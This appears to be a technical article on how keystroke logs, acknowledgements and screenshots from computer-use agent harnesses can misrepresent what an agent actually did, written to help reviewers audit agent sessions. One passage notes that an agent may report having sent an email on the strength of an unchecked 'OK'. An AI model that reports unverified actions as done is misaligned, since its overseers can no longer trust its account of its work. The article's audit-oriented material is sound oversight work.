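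The other problem is that the log can name the wrong target window. In the same recorder's log, a person clicks a point in a File Explorer window, but the entry lists the recorder's own control panel. The next entries show that File Explorer became the active window 0.17 seconds after the click, and they list it correctly for a double-click at the same point. The field holds whichever window was active when the recorder wrote the entry. Ctrl+Enter could cause the opposite error, because the keystroke closes the reply box and a recorder that checks the focus slightly late would report the inbox as the target.

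A screenshot doesn't always show which window is receiving the agent's input. By default, cua-driver sends clicks and keystrokes to a window without bringing it to the front. A screenshot of the whole display could show a spreadsheet while the agent sends an email from a window behind it.

The log should record the acknowledgement exactly as the harness returned it. Cua's action results distinguish between effects the driver confirmed by reading them back, effects it couldn't verify, and suspected failures. A logger that records all three as "success" loses this distinction, which is the information a reviewer needs most.

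With frame identifiers in the log, the reviewer doesn't have to match images to entries by time. In Cua's sample trace, the entry for a click includes the name of the screenshot file captured after it. Several entries in a batch share the same pair of frames, so the click, the typing and Ctrl+Enter would all list frames 41 and 42. A reader who saw only the last entry might wonder why the reply box is empty in its "before" frame.

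### Matching events to frames

Without such identifiers, the reviewer has to match keystrokes to frames by time, which works only if the clocks agree. Suppose a hook on the virtual machine timestamps the keystrokes, while the harness timestamps the frames on another computer whose clock is 1.1 seconds slow. Frame 42, which shows the inbox, is then stamped 14:03:21.860 instead of 14:03:22.960. When the record is sorted by time, this frame falls after the agent types "Approved" but before it presses Ctrl+Enter. A reviewer would conclude that something else closed the reply box and that Ctrl+Enter went to the inbox.

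Visible typing can expose an error like this. In the GitHub search that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the person pressed I at 28.162 seconds and T at 28.340 seconds. The frame for that step shows "gi", so it must come from after the I was pressed and before the T appeared. A single half-typed word can align the log with the video to within about two tenths of a second, plus the time the application took to draw the letters.

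Using a single clock can also cause problems, because computers correct their clocks against a server, which may move the time forward or back during a session. A monotonic clock, which only counts up from a starting point, avoids this. Cua's sample entry contains both a calendar time and the number of seconds since the trace began. The calendar time is needed to compare the entry with outside evidence such as a mail server's log.

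Even with perfect clocks, a screenshot's timestamp could mark when the harness requested, received or saved the image. The application's delay matters more. If the mail program takes two seconds to close the reply box, frame 42 still shows the box with "Approved" in it, and the inbox first appears in frame 43, after the agent's next action. A reviewer who compares only neighbouring frames would then conclude that the next action closed the box.

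Researchers who prepare training data sometimes choose the frames differently on purpose. *OpenCUA* pairs each action with a frame from just before it, but for a mouse click it goes back to before the pointer started moving and takes the last visibly different frame. Otherwise, the pointer would already be on the correct button, and an agent could learn to click wherever the pointer is. This is sensible for training, but the image paired with a click in such a dataset may predate the click by more than a reviewer would assume.

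Recordings also often have fewer images than events. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that puts video, keyboard and mouse input on one timeline, then links grouped actions to selected images. The resulting 350 demonstrations average about 24 images for 32 to 35 actions. The actions also link to times in the video, so a reader can look up what happened between the selected images.

Accessibility trees can also be out of date. The recorder for *A11y-CUA Dataset* saves a new tree when the focus moves to a different window, or when the tree has changed and a 15-second waiting period is over. The last tree saved before Ctrl+Enter might therefore show an empty reply box if the agent typed "Approved" after that save. *Work2Skill* similarly warns that its snapshots "need not reflect the exact action-time state".

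### What recorders keep and leave out

Raw keyboard and mouse input is bulky, so most recorders or their companion software condense it. Annotators recorded the *OpenCUA* demonstrations with the AgentNet Tool, which captures screen video, input and accessibility trees. A typical task can produce thousands of low-level events. The researchers' software merges consecutive key presses into text strings and modifier combinations into hotkeys, and the finished demonstrations average 18.6 steps.

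Condensing a log can remove what a reviewer is looking for. The software in *ShowUI-Aloha* accounts for Backspace so that the cleaned log reproduces the final text. If an agent typed "Declined", deleted it and typed "Approved", a log cleaned this way would contain only "Approved". The deleted answer may matter, for instance if the mail program saved it in a draft or a colleague could see the text as it was typed. Developers should keep the raw log with the condensed one, as *Work2Skill* does by supplying key logs with its action records.

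The recorder for *A11y-CUA Dataset* is unusually detailed. Each entry includes the program, the window title, the focused element, the element under the pointer and the time. Hotkey entries also include a guess at the hotkey's purpose, such as "copy" or "save". The recorder leaves out key releases, which the researchers considered uninformative, and they checked that they could replay sessions accurately without them. But a release would show a reviewer how long a key was held, which matters because holding Delete can remove a whole paragraph. The recorder also logs no key press for a modifier used on its own, such as the Windows key, which opens the Start menu.

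A recorder may not capture every type of action it is listed as supporting. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) defines ten types of action for recording and replay, but its recorder reliably produces only eight of them. If a log contains no pointer movements, the agent may have made none, or the recorder may not save them.

The recordings made by cua-driver come closest to the entry described above, because they cover an agent's actions and not a person's. According to Cua's reference page for Linux, the driver creates a numbered folder for every action, containing:

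- the name of the action, its full arguments, its result and the time
- a screenshot of the target window from before the action and another from after it
- the accessibility information for the application before and after
- a note on any of these that the driver failed to capture

Clicks also have an image with a red marker at the point clicked, which is not possible for keystrokes. The screenshots show only the target window, so they can miss a notice or dialog that appears in a separate window. The earlier version described in *Demonstrations, skills, and trajectories* saved a screenshot only after the action, so older recordings may lack the image from before it.

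Recording stops when the driver stops, and it stays off after a restart until someone turns it on again. The folder numbers then start from 1, so a reviewer who finds a series from 1 to 40 that looks complete should check that it covers the whole session.

The driver could also replay every action in a recording, although Cua has marked this feature for removal after November 26, 2026. Keyboard actions replay well because they don't depend on where a button is. Replaying is useful for testing software, but replaying the email example in a live account could send the colleague a second reply.

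### Keys drawn on the video

A recording can also show the keys as labels on the picture. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes how the company, which makes a terminal and coding agents, labels recordings of agents testing software in an isolated environment. After the agent finishes, Warp adds ripples where the agent clicked and labels for shortcuts such as Ctrl+C, Return and Escape. It labels typed text only as "typing…" to avoid exposing anything sensitive.

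In the email example, a viewer of such a video would see a ripple in the reply box, then "typing…", then the label for Ctrl+Enter. The labels would not include the word "Approved", so the viewer would have to read it in the picture, where it might appear for less than a fifth of a second. If the reply box were a password field, neither the labels nor the picture would show the text.

Warp also cuts the time when the agent is thinking or waiting. This makes a long session quick to watch, but a position in the video no longer corresponds to a time in the session. The cuts may also remove evidence, such as a notice that the email was undeliverable, if it appeared while the agent was planning its next step and disappeared before the next action.

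Warp uses a list of successful interactions to choose which parts of a recording to keep, so a failed interaction could be missing as well. Warp also discards the video if someone cancels the conversation during a recording. A user who stops an agent for doing something alarming would therefore lose the recording of what it did, though any separate log might survive.

Labels in a video don't always come from the input. Playwright, the browser-control library, lets a script add its own text to a video, such as callouts or full-screen chapter titles. The example in Playwright's *Video Recording* displays the title "Adding Todo Items" before the script types anything. A script could display "Ctrl+Enter" in the same way and then fail before pressing the keys, so the label shows only what the script's author intended. For debugging, *Video Recording* instead recommends Playwright's traces, which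 contain the actions, page snapshots and network traffic.

Zhang and colleagues wrote keystrokes to a file with timestamps instead of drawing them as labels. They adapted code from KeyCastOW, a program that displays keystrokes on the screen. A file is less convenient to watch, but a reviewer can search it for every Ctrl+Enter in a session or count the presses of Tab.

### From keys to expected outcomes

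Searching the log for Ctrl+S can miss saves, because an agent can also save a file by clicking a Save button. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), a labelling system meant to give both actions the same label.

MAP labels each action in stages. Fixed rules first separate shortcuts from ordinary typing, using a dictionary of about 400 known shortcuts, including screen-reader commands, and their expected outcomes. For example, Shift+H can type a capital H in a text field or jump to the next heading when a screen reader is running. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then chooses from fixed lists which element the action applied to, what changed and where. The model can answer "unknown" if the record contains too little evidence. Later stages group the actions into methods, such as editing a document, and goals.

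The model receives the keys, the application, the window title, the focused element and the surrounding actions. It does not receive screenshots, the task description or any record of whether the task succeeded, so MAP tests how much can be learned from an event log alone.

To check the labels, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues annotated 2,342 actions from 30 sessions by hand. The table shows how often MAP chose the same consequence as the human annotator, averaged over the sessions in each group:

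| Sessions | Number | Actions | Same consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people, A11y-CUA | 10 | 534 | 90.0% |
| Blind people, A11y-CUA | 5 | 324 | 86.9% |
| Agent with mouse and keyboard, A11y-CUA | 5 | 308 | 79.2% |
| Agents, AgentSynth | 5 | 978 | 88.4% |
| People, AgentNet | 5 | 198 | 89.0% |
| All | 30 | 2,342 | 87.3% |

MAP agreed with the annotators less often on where the change occurred, in 77.3% of cases on average. This matters because a reviewer who knows only that something closed can't tell whether it was a menu or an unsent email.

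At 79.2% agreement, the annotator would label about 12 consequences differently from MAP in a session of 60 actions. The figure comes from only five sessions, which varied widely, so the true rate for agents could be noticeably higher or lower. Agreement was 88.4% for AgentSynth, the other set of agent sessions. But the annotators there had only the recorded actions and accompanying text, whereas for the A11y-CUA sessions they also watched video of the screen. The AgentSynth score is therefore weaker evidence of whether MAP's labels match what happened on the computer.

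The percentages also combine clicks and keystrokes, and clicks usually have more visible effects. As an example of what a log can miss, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that a key press may move a screen reader's focus without leaving any record of the move. They don't report how often MAP was right about shortcuts alone.

A label such as "save" is best read as the expected outcome of a keystroke. That expectation depends only on the keystroke, the neighbouring log entries and the part of the computer's state that the log records, such as the active window and the focused field. The real outcome depends on the computer's whole state, so it can differ from the label when something the log doesn't record affects the result.

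Suppose Thunderbird's warning about Ctrl+Enter is turned on at one computer and off at another. If Ctrl+Enter is the last entry in both logs, and both list the same compose window and message field, MAP has no basis for giving them different labels. A frame captured a second later would distinguish the two cases, because only one screen would show the warning dialog.

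## Keystrokes that are logged but never take effect

Suppose the log for the email example contains the click, the typing and Ctrl+Enter, each with the acknowledgement "OK", but the colleague never receives a reply. Ctrl+Enter may have had no effect because the harness didn't send the keys, the operating system blocked them, or the mail program ignored them. In each case the log can look the same as if the reply had gone out.

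### What an acknowledgement proves

A harness presses a key by calling a function in another program or in the operating system, and it reports success when the function returns without an error. Most of these reports don't cover what the key then does in an application such as a mail program, because that isn't part of the call.

Many published interfaces require no more than this. Anthropic accepts a bare "OK" for any keyboard action. *KeyPressResult*, in the AWS documentation for the agent service Bedrock AgentCore, allows only the values `SUCCESS` and `FAILED`, plus an error message for failures. It has no value for keys that were sent but whose effect is unknown. Orgo, a company that rents out cloud computers for agents, returns slightly more. The example response in its *Press key* documentation contains `success: true`, the action name `key_press`, and the key name from the request.

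Details like that key name can look like evidence even though they only repeat the request. Anthropic's sample handler answers a typing request with `typed:` and the requested text, but it is placeholder code that doesn't type anything. If a developer forgot to replace it, the log would contain `typed: Approved` although no key was pressed. A working handler can also build its acknowledgement from the request after sending the keys, so matching text in the log doesn't show that the word reached the reply box.

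The model also receives these acknowledgements. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after each step. An agent that reports at the end of a session that it sent the reply may be relying on the same "OK" that the reviewer has already read.

Cua applies a stricter standard when it tests cua-driver. Cua says "A tool returning ok is not evidence", so a test passes only if the application's or desktop's own state changed, or if the driver correctly refused the action.

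### Keys the harness never sends

The sample handler in Google's documentation has no code for any of the four key actions that Google's current models can request. For example, a `hotkey` request for Ctrl+Enter reaches the last branch, which only prints "Warning: Custom or unhandled function hotkey". The handler then returns an empty result, and the sample code adds the page's address and a screenshot, so the model receives a normal-looking response with no error.

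The program's console output contains the warning, but the line "Executing: hotkey" appears just above it, because the handler prints that line before it looks for matching code. A developer who saves only the results sent to the model loses both lines. In the email example, the screenshot would still show the failure, because the reply box would be open with "Approved" in it. If the agent had requested Ctrl+S in an online editor, the screenshot would probably look just as the reviewer expected.

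Anthropic's placeholder handler also lacks code for the `key` action, but it raises an error. The sample loop returns "Error: Unknown or unimplemented member: key" to the model and skips the rest of the batch, so the failure is in the log.

A harness can also support key presses but not recognise a particular key name. On Linux, the names usually come from a fixed list belonging to X11, a system for handling windows and input. Orgo warns that a key press "does nothing or returns an error" if the name isn't on the list or has the wrong case, such as `return` instead of `Return`.

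Whether an invalid key name produces an error or an "OK" depends partly on the harness, because xdotool does report such errors. Joe Consultant (2016), in *Sending a pipe symbol with xdotool*, asked it to press `|` and got the message "Invalid key sequence '|'", since xdotool expects the name `bar`. According to *cmd_key.c* in its source code, xdotool also exits with a failure status. A harness that ignores both the message and the status would still return "OK".

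The same code shows that xdotool can return a failure status even after pressing some keys. When one command lists several keys and one name is invalid, xdotool reports that name and still presses the others. For example, `xdotool key ctrl+a delete` would select all the text but not delete it, because the valid name is `Delete`. The next frame would show the text highlighted.

Other tools check the key name themselves. agent-desktop, a command-line tool for controlling desktop applications, returns `INVALID_ARGS` for an unknown key and `ACTION_FAILED` in the rare case that the operating system rejects the key. It returns neither code when an application receives the key but ignores it.

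Some harnesses deliberately block certain key presses. According to Nous Research, Hermes Agent blocks the shortcuts for logging out, locking the screen and emptying the trash, and returns an error. It also requires approval for key presses, and by default it blocks them in scheduled runs where nobody can give it. These blocked key presses are easy to find if the log contains results as well as requests.

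Older recordings may lack such errors. Cua (2026) lists a June 2026 change to cua-driver that makes actions in dead sessions "fail loudly", which suggests that earlier versions didn't always return an error. A reviewer of a recording from before then should find out which version of the driver the harness used.

### Keys the operating system blocks

Windows gives every program an integrity level, and programs run as administrator get a higher one. Under User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), a program can send simulated input only to programs at its own level or below. An agent's harness normally runs at the ordinary level, so its keystrokes may not reach an installer running as administrator.

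Windows harnesses often send keys through the system function SendInput. It returns the number of events it inserted into the keyboard or mouse input stream, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. For Ctrl+Enter, a return value of 4 means Windows inserted all four press and release events, but it doesn't show which window received them or what they did there.

Microsoft adds that SendInput fails when UIPI blocks it, but that neither the return value nor the error code will indicate that UIPI was the cause. The documentation doesn't specify what a call blocked by UIPI returns, and it says a return value of zero means another thread had already blocked the input. So a harness can't use the return value to rule out UIPI, and if it treats any nonzero value as success, it may acknowledge keys that never arrived.

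According to Nous Research, a click on an administrator's window returns success but does nothing, even though the window looks normal in the screenshot. The window's accessibility tree is empty, so a reviewer who sees buttons in the screenshot but no elements in the tree has good reason to suspect User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI).

Nous Research also reports that keyboard events partly bypass the block, so keys are less predictable than clicks. Tab and Enter can still operate an administrator's dialog. If an agent clicked "Cancel" without effect and then pressed Enter, the Enter may have activated whichever button had the focus, so a reviewer can't assume that Windows blocked both the click and the keystroke.

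cua-driver is meant to refuse such targets. However, Cua's *Platform support* describes some of them as unproven and lists a controlled test of the UIPI refusal as work still to do.

The Windows sign-in screen has a similar problem, because Windows keeps it on a separate desktop with its own access rights. In *SendInput doesn't work but it doesn't return an error*, Campos Magencio describes a customer whose program used SendInput to send keys and mouse input to that screen. Every call reported success but had no effect. The program was on the right desktop but lacked one access right, and the input worked once it requested that right. If an agent's password keystrokes failed this way, a frame from just before Enter would show an empty field instead of dots.

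Many Linux desktops now use Wayland instead of X11. Cua's *Linux and Wayland* explains that X11 lets one program send keys to another program's window, and that Wayland's designers deliberately removed this ability. cua-driver can still put text into many fields through the accessibility interface, but a shortcut needs real key events, and Wayland delivers those to whichever window has focus.

If the target is a background window, cua-driver refuses the shortcut with the code `background_unavailable`, because the keys could go to the wrong application. In the email example, "Approved" could appear in the reply box while the driver refused Ctrl+Enter. Both the log and the next frame would show that the email was still unsent. The agent might then bring the window forward and try again, leaving two Ctrl+Enter requests in the log for one sent email. To count sent emails, a reviewer has to leave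 out the refused requests.

### Keys the application ignores

Sometimes keystrokes get past the operating system but the application discards them. Normally, xdotool sends keys to the active window. If the command names a window, xdotool uses a different method, and the X11 server flags each event as artificial. Many programs reject flagged events, and Arch Linux's *XDOTOOL(1)* calls the problem "fairly common". The terminal program xterm has a menu option for accepting these events.

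xdotool's exit status covers only its own attempt to send the events, so it can be zero even if the program rejected them. The logged command is more useful. The option `--window` means that xdotool addressed the keys to a window, but the option isn't always there. In `xdotool getactivewindow key ctrl+Return`, the first part looks up the active window and the second part sends the keys to it by the flagged method. The command `xdotool key ctrl+Return` reaches the same window without the flag. A log that contains only "Ctrl+Enter" doesn't show which command the harness ran.

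Some text editors discard simulated keys whichever method the harness uses. In August 2026, Nous Research found this in Kate, KWrite and KDevelop, three programs from the Linux desktop project KDE that share a text-editing component. The driver returned the message "Typed N characters into the focused widget", but rereading the accessibility tree showed that none of the text had arrived. The same method worked in KDE's calculator and in Chrome, so the fault was in the editing component, not the driver.

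Here, comparing the log with the next frame reveals the failure, because the logged text is missing from the editor. Nous Research tells the agent to stop typing after one such failure, write the file with a separate file tool, and let the editor reload it. This can be confusing, because the finished document may contain exactly the text in the typing request even though none of it came from the keyboard.

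Applications built with Qt 6, a widely used toolkit for graphical programs, behave similarly in one experimental setup on the Linux desktop Hyprland. They accept an agent's clicks in the background but accept keys only in the user's active window. Cua's driver has built-in handling for this case, so it rejects the keys with `client_drops_background_keys` instead of reporting that it typed them.

On a Mac, cua-driver can read and click controls in a minimized window through the accessibility interface, but Return, Space and Tab have no effect there because the window can't get real keyboard focus. The early version described in Cua's *Known limits* still returned success when it sent Return to a minimized window. The only sign of the failure was the system's alert beep, which didn't always sound.

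A frame of the whole screen doesn't help here because it doesn't show the minimized window. The agent could fill in a form, press Return and receive a positive acknowledgement, and the frames would look the same whether or not the form was submitted. An accessibility tree saved afterwards might still contain the text in the unsent form. Cua's *Troubleshoot* recommends clicking the form's button through the accessibility interface instead of pressing Return.

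Remote desktops can pass some keys and lose others. In filleton's *[2.0.x] Citrix issue with keyboard*, a user of the automation program SikuliX reported that ordinary text reached an application running through Citrix, a remote-desktop system, but Enter did nothing. The same script worked in a local program. Turning off SikuliX's automatic detection of the keyboard layout fixed the problem. A reviewer who sees that the text arrived might assume that the Enter after it did too. If Enter was meant to submit a form, the next frame would show the form still open.

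When a person presses Cmd+A, macOS translates the keys into the editing command "select all". Keys that a program sends through Chrome's debugging interface skip this translation, so the program has to attach the command itself. Playwright does this automatically, but a developer who uses the interface directly may leave it out. The page then receives the key press but selects nothing. Even a log recorded inside the page, the closest of the four places to the effect, would contain Cmd+A.

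A failed "select all" usually becomes visible when the agent types, because the old text is still there. A failed "copy" is harder to notice because Cmd+C leaves the screen unchanged even when it works. The failure shows only when the agent pastes and something older appears.

Google's sample handler can have the opposite problem. Before typing, it always presses Meta+A and Backspace to clear the field. Meta is the Cmd key on a Mac, but Windows and Linux normally use Ctrl+A to select all text, so Meta+A has no effect there and Backspace deletes only one character. If the reply box contained "Declined" with the text cursor at the end, the reply would become "DeclineApproved", although the model's request contains only "Approved".

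### When a lost keystroke shows on screen

The notation from the section on shortcuts makes it possible to say when a reviewer can detect these failures. If key k works in state s, the next frame shows R(T(s, k)). If the key does nothing, the computer is still in state s and the next frame shows R(s). When the acknowledgement is positive either way, the log and the frame can expose the failure only if these two images differ:

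R(T(s, k)) ≠ R(s)

A hidden change, such as copying text with Ctrl+C, doesn't meet this condition. Here is how this works out for some of the earlier examples, with a frame captured after each keystroke:

| Logged keystroke | Frame if it worked | Frame if it did nothing | Can a reviewer tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type "Approved" in the reply box | The word in the box | An empty box | Yes |
| Type a password in a web form | Twelve dots | An empty field | Yes |
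| Type a password at a sudo prompt with echo off | A blank prompt | A blank prompt | No |
| Ctrl+Enter in the reply box | The inbox | The reply box, still open | Yes |
| Ctrl+S, in an editor that marks unsaved files | No asterisk | An asterisk | Yes |
| Ctrl+S, in an editor that doesn't | The document | The document | No |
| Ctrl+C | The selected text | The selected text | No |

A "yes" in this table can become a "no" when the agent batches its actions. Suppose it types "Approved", presses Ctrl+Enter, clicks on the next email and only then takes a screenshot. The screenshot shows the next email whether or not the reply was sent. If the mail program ignored Ctrl+Enter, it may have saved the reply as a draft when the agent clicked away. Anthropic's rule that a harness must stop a batch at the first failure doesn't prevent this, because the harness receives no error.

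A keystroke can also look lost when the application is slow. An agent that sees the reply box still open may press Ctrl+Enter again before the box closes. The log would then contain two presses with positive acknowledgements, and the next frame would show the inbox. The reviewer could conclude that the email probably went out, but could not tell which press sent it.

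## Keystrokes that take effect differently from the log

A keystroke can work normally and still do something that a reader of the log wouldn't expect. Suppose the agent in the email example asks the harness to type "#1182 approved", but the reply box has lost focus, so the open conversation receives the keys. If Gmail's keyboard shortcuts are on, the `#` deletes the conversation. The log records the typing request and the acknowledgement "OK", but not the deletion.

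The state after a key press, T(s, k), depends on both the key k and the state s in which it arrives. A reviewer can misjudge the result by assuming the wrong state, such as the wrong focused field, or by assuming that the program received exactly the keys in the log.

### The wrong window, field or mode

*A3* (2025), which tests agents on Android phones, lists typing before selecting the search bar or another field among the agents' most common errors. The training data may be the cause. Some people who recorded demonstrations tapped the field before typing, while others didn't because the app had already selected it. Typing without tapping first is therefore correct in some apps and a mistake in others.

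The focus can also be in the wrong program. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a set of office tasks on Windows, an agent had to copy data from Excel into Word, but it failed to switch windows and pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. A log would contain a copy, an attempt to switch and a paste, as it would if the agent had succeeded. If the agent pasted over the cells it had copied, the spreadsheet's values would not change, and the only clear evidence of the error would be the missing data in Word.

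Sometimes the right window opens too late to appear in the first screenshot. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness that returns a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action, whereas typical harnesses take two to three seconds. In one run, the agent opened a Save As dialog that was missing from the first screenshot. The dialog appeared in the next one, which the agent requested 5.8 seconds later without doing anything in between.

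An agent that sends the Save As shortcut, a file name and Enter in one fast batch could type the name into the document before the dialog opens. If the dialog then opens before Enter arrives, the application saves the document under its default name, with the intended file name in the text, but the log would look like that of an ordinary save.

Even in the right window, the effect of a key can depend on the program's mode. Vim, a text editor that runs in a terminal, starts in a mode where letters are commands, and the agent has to press `i` or a similar key before it can enter text. If it forgets, the first letter runs a command:

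| Logged text | What the first key does | Result in the file |
|---|---|---|
| "add VAT" | `a` starts text entry after the cursor | "dd VAT" inside an existing line |
| "ok" | `o` opens a new line below | A new line containing "k" |
| "Sent Monday" | `S` clears the current line | "ent Monday" in place of that line |

The agent deletes a line of the file by typing "Sent Monday", although the log contains only those two ordinary words. Screen readers also have modes, so Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues check whether a screen reader was running before they label a combination such as Shift+H.

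A frame often shows that keystrokes went to the wrong target, because the text appears elsewhere or a word is incomplete. If a pop-up takes the focus while the agent is typing "Approved", the reply box might contain "Appro" and the pop-up "ved". In Vim, the word "INSERT" at the bottom of the window normally shows that letters will go into the text.

A harness can also record which element has keyboard focus. Open Skill Index's *hive.browser-automation*, a set of instructions for browser agents, describes a click that returns details of the element then in focus, including its role and position. The agent can use these details to check that it clicked the right field, and a reviewer can use them to see where the next text probably went.

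### The wrong characters

A harness that simulates a keyboard converts each character into a key, and the operating system converts the key back into a character. If the two use different keyboard layouts, the text entered can differ from the text the harness was given.

In *SIkuli typing special characters*, Bate described a script for the automation program SikuliX that was supposed to type a surname. The log contained `TYPE "O'connor"`, but the screen showed "Oçonnor". Nobody answered Bate's question about this. The likely cause is a keyboard layout such as US-International, in which the apostrophe key types nothing at first but adds an accent to the next letter. In that layout, an apostrophe followed by "c" gives "ç".

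PyAutoGUI, a Python library that many harnesses use to control the mouse and keyboard, can type `>` when a script asks for `<`. Blay asked about this error, and Filip Müller explained that PyAutoGUI finds the key for a character and then uses a simple rule to decide whether to hold Shift. It holds Shift for both `<` and `>`, so on a keyboard where the two characters share a key, it types `>` for both.

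Blay replied that the keyboard was an ordinary one with separate keys for the two characters. Linux's standard layouts could explain this, because they define an extra key with `<` and `>` on it, even if the physical keyboard doesn't have one. A program that picks the extra key and also holds Shift types `>`.

The error can destroy data. In a terminal, `sort < names.txt` displays the lines of the file in sorted order. With the sign reversed, `sort > names.txt` empties the file and waits for new input.

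Pasting `<` from the clipboard solved the problem for Blay. A harness for a US keyboard can also press Shift and the comma key explicitly. A log of delivered events would then contain Ctrl+V or Shift+comma, while the log of requested actions would still contain `<`.

Aggarwal and colleagues found the same reversal when they tested tools that current agents use. Their test suite, CUA-AutoDebug, sends input to an application that records every key and click it receives, then compares that record with the input sent. When the harness sent input through PyAutoGUI and a remote connection, 11 of 94 cases failed. The failures included `<` arriving as `>`, missing accented letters, and a shell variable that the shell replaced with its value before typing began. After the researchers corrected their harness, it passed all 470 tests. The 94 cases cover many different actions, so the failure rate for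 ordinary English text is probably much lower.

Passwords are especially likely to be mistyped because they often contain symbols. In *PyAutogui write Dollar Sign Dutch keyboard not working*, alato (2022) describes automating a login from a computer with a Belgian keyboard, where PyAutoGUI typed `*` for every `$`. The two characters share a key on that keyboard, with `*` on Shift. If a password contains a `$`, the text in the log matches the stored password, but the login fails. A keyed fingerprint doesn't reveal the error if the harness calculates it from the requested text.

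Shift can also stay down for too long. In *type() functions type incorrect characters*, a SikuliX user on a Mac tried to type the path `/Users/abc/Desktop/a_b_c&D/File1` and got `?Users/abc/DESKTOP/a_b_c&D?FILE!`. Holding Shift would capitalize the rest of "Desktop" and "File" and turn a slash into `?` and the 1 into `!`. The same command worked on two earlier versions of macOS.

In Playwright, a browser-control library, holding Shift affects individual key presses but not the text-typing function, according to Playwright's *Keyboard*. If a log contains a request to hold Shift followed by one to type "approved", a reader could expect capitals, but Playwright types the word in lowercase.

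#### Missing and repeated characters

Characters can disappear if an application is too busy to accept them. *fix(web-integration): prevent dropped characters when input re-renders mid-type* (quanru, 2026) describes this problem in Midscene, an open-source library for controlling browsers and phones. On iPhones, the library sends a whole string in one request, and the keys arrive about 30 to 50 milliseconds apart. If the app is busy for longer than that, it loses every key that arrives during that time, so "Al is amazing" became "Al mazing". The proposed fix sends one character at a time, with 80-millisecond pauses.

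A missing character is easy to overlook in a number. If an app drops one zero from "15000", the result is still a plausible amount. Characters can also arrive in the wrong order. Heyer's *type command turns characters in message string* reports that "hello" frequently arrived as "ehllo" in an early version of SikuliX, a bug the developers later fixed.

Other errors add characters. A keyboard function from Browser Use sent each key's text twice, once when the key went down and again in a separate text event. According to *fix: prevent duplicate character insertion in press_key() for contenteditable* (TheMapleBin, 2026), Chrome could insert both in fields with formatted text, so 你好 became 你你好好.

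#### Input methods

People usually type Chinese by spelling the pronunciation in Latin letters and choosing from the characters that a program called an input method suggests. The input method receives the keys before the application does, so if it is in Chinese mode when an agent types English words or code, it treats the letters as pronunciation.

In *WindowsWorld*, keystrokes that agents sent through PyAutoGUI were intercepted. When one agent had to write a Python program, some of the code came out in Chinese characters. The intercepted keys also triggered unintended shortcuts and caused errors when agents tried to open files. The log of such a session would contain the correct code or file name.

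An input method can also work in most applications but fail in one. In *Chinese IME punctuation input loses every other keypress*, a user pressed the period key four times in CodeMirror, a code editor embedded in web pages, and only two periods appeared. Four appeared in an ordinary text field in the same browser.

A reviewer can find these errors in readable text by comparing a sharp frame or the finished document with the log, character by character. A masked field shows at most that the number of dots is wrong, and substitutions such as `*` for `$` don't change that number. For masked fields, the reviewer can type the same symbols into a readable field on a copy of the machine with the same harness, keyboard layout and input method. This works only if the developer saved those settings, because an ordinary typing request doesn't include them.

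Logs of key events inside a web page can omit characters that an agent typed. When a character isn't on a US keyboard, Playwright inserts it without a key press. If an agent types "José", a recorder that listens only for key presses would list J, o and s, although the page received the whole name.

### Changes the application makes

An application can receive exactly the right characters and then change them. Code editors are a common example because many of them indent new lines automatically. Suppose an agent asks the harness to type this Python program, which prints every name in a list that isn't blank and then prints "done":

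```
for name in names:
    if name:
        print(name)
print("done")
```

Assume that after each press of Enter the editor repeats the indentation of the previous line, and that it adds four more spaces if that line ended with a colon. The spaces in the logged text then come on top of the editor's own:

| Line | Spaces from the editor | Spaces from the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for name in names:` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
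| `if name:` | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| `print(name)` | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| `print("done")` | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The file therefore contains this:

```
for name in names:
        if name:
                    print(name)
                    print("done")
```

Python uses indentation to determine which lines belong together. The version in the file is still valid, so it runs without an error. With the names Ana and Ben, the logged program prints "Ana", "Ben", "done", but the program in the file prints "Ana", "done", "Ben", "done". A reviewer who ran the code from the log would not get the same output as the agent.

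Many editors also insert a closing bracket when the agent types an opening one. If the agent then types the closing bracket on the same line, the editor usually moves the cursor past the existing bracket instead of adding another. In languages that put a block's closing brace on its own line, the editor may not match the typed brace to the one it inserted, and the file ends up with an extra brace.

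Automatic completion can change what Enter does. Suppose an Excel column contains the entry "Approved with changes", and the agent types "Approved" in a cell below it and presses Enter. Excel suggests the rest of the earlier entry and Enter accepts it, so the cell contains "Approved with changes". In a code editor, Enter may insert the highlighted suggestion instead of starting a new line.

Excel converts some entries to other types of data. An agent that types the invoice number "00417" into an ordinary cell gets the number 417, and "3-4" becomes a date. Word processors correct spelling and replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, which can break a command that someone later copies from the document.

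The place where text appears can change while the agent is typing. Robinson (2024), in *Typing into Bitbucket comment fields is sometimes dropping characters*, reported a fault in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, that sometimes moved the text cursor to the start of a comment field. If the cursor moved after the first five letters of "Approved", the field would contain "vedAppro". WebKit's developers fixed the fault the following month.

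The finished file or cell is the best evidence of what the application did with the text. A frame can mislead if the harness captured it too early, because many programs correct a word only after the next space or Enter. In the spreadsheet example, though, a frame from just before Enter would explain the result, because it would show "Approved" followed by the highlighted suggestion. If the file has changed since the session, a reviewer can type the logged text into a copy of the same program with the same settings, since automatic indentation, completion and correction can be on for one user and off for another.

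### One request, several keystrokes

The harness can also turn a single request into several keystrokes. Google's documentation describes the `type` action only as "Types text", but its sample handler presses Meta+A and Backspace before typing the text and, if the request specifies it, Enter afterwards. In the earlier example, this sequence changed "Declined" to "DeclineApproved".

Playwright lists Meta+A as the select-all shortcut only for macOS, so on other systems the result depends on the position of the text cursor. Suppose the supplier's order form contains the quantity 12, and the model asks the harness to type "5" and press Enter:

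| System | Text cursor | After Meta+A and Backspace | After typing "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | Anywhere in the field | Empty | 5 |
| Windows or Linux | After the 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Windows or Linux | Between the digits | 2 | 52 |
| Windows or Linux | Before the 1 | 12 | 512 |
| Windows or Linux | Field already selected | Empty | 5 |

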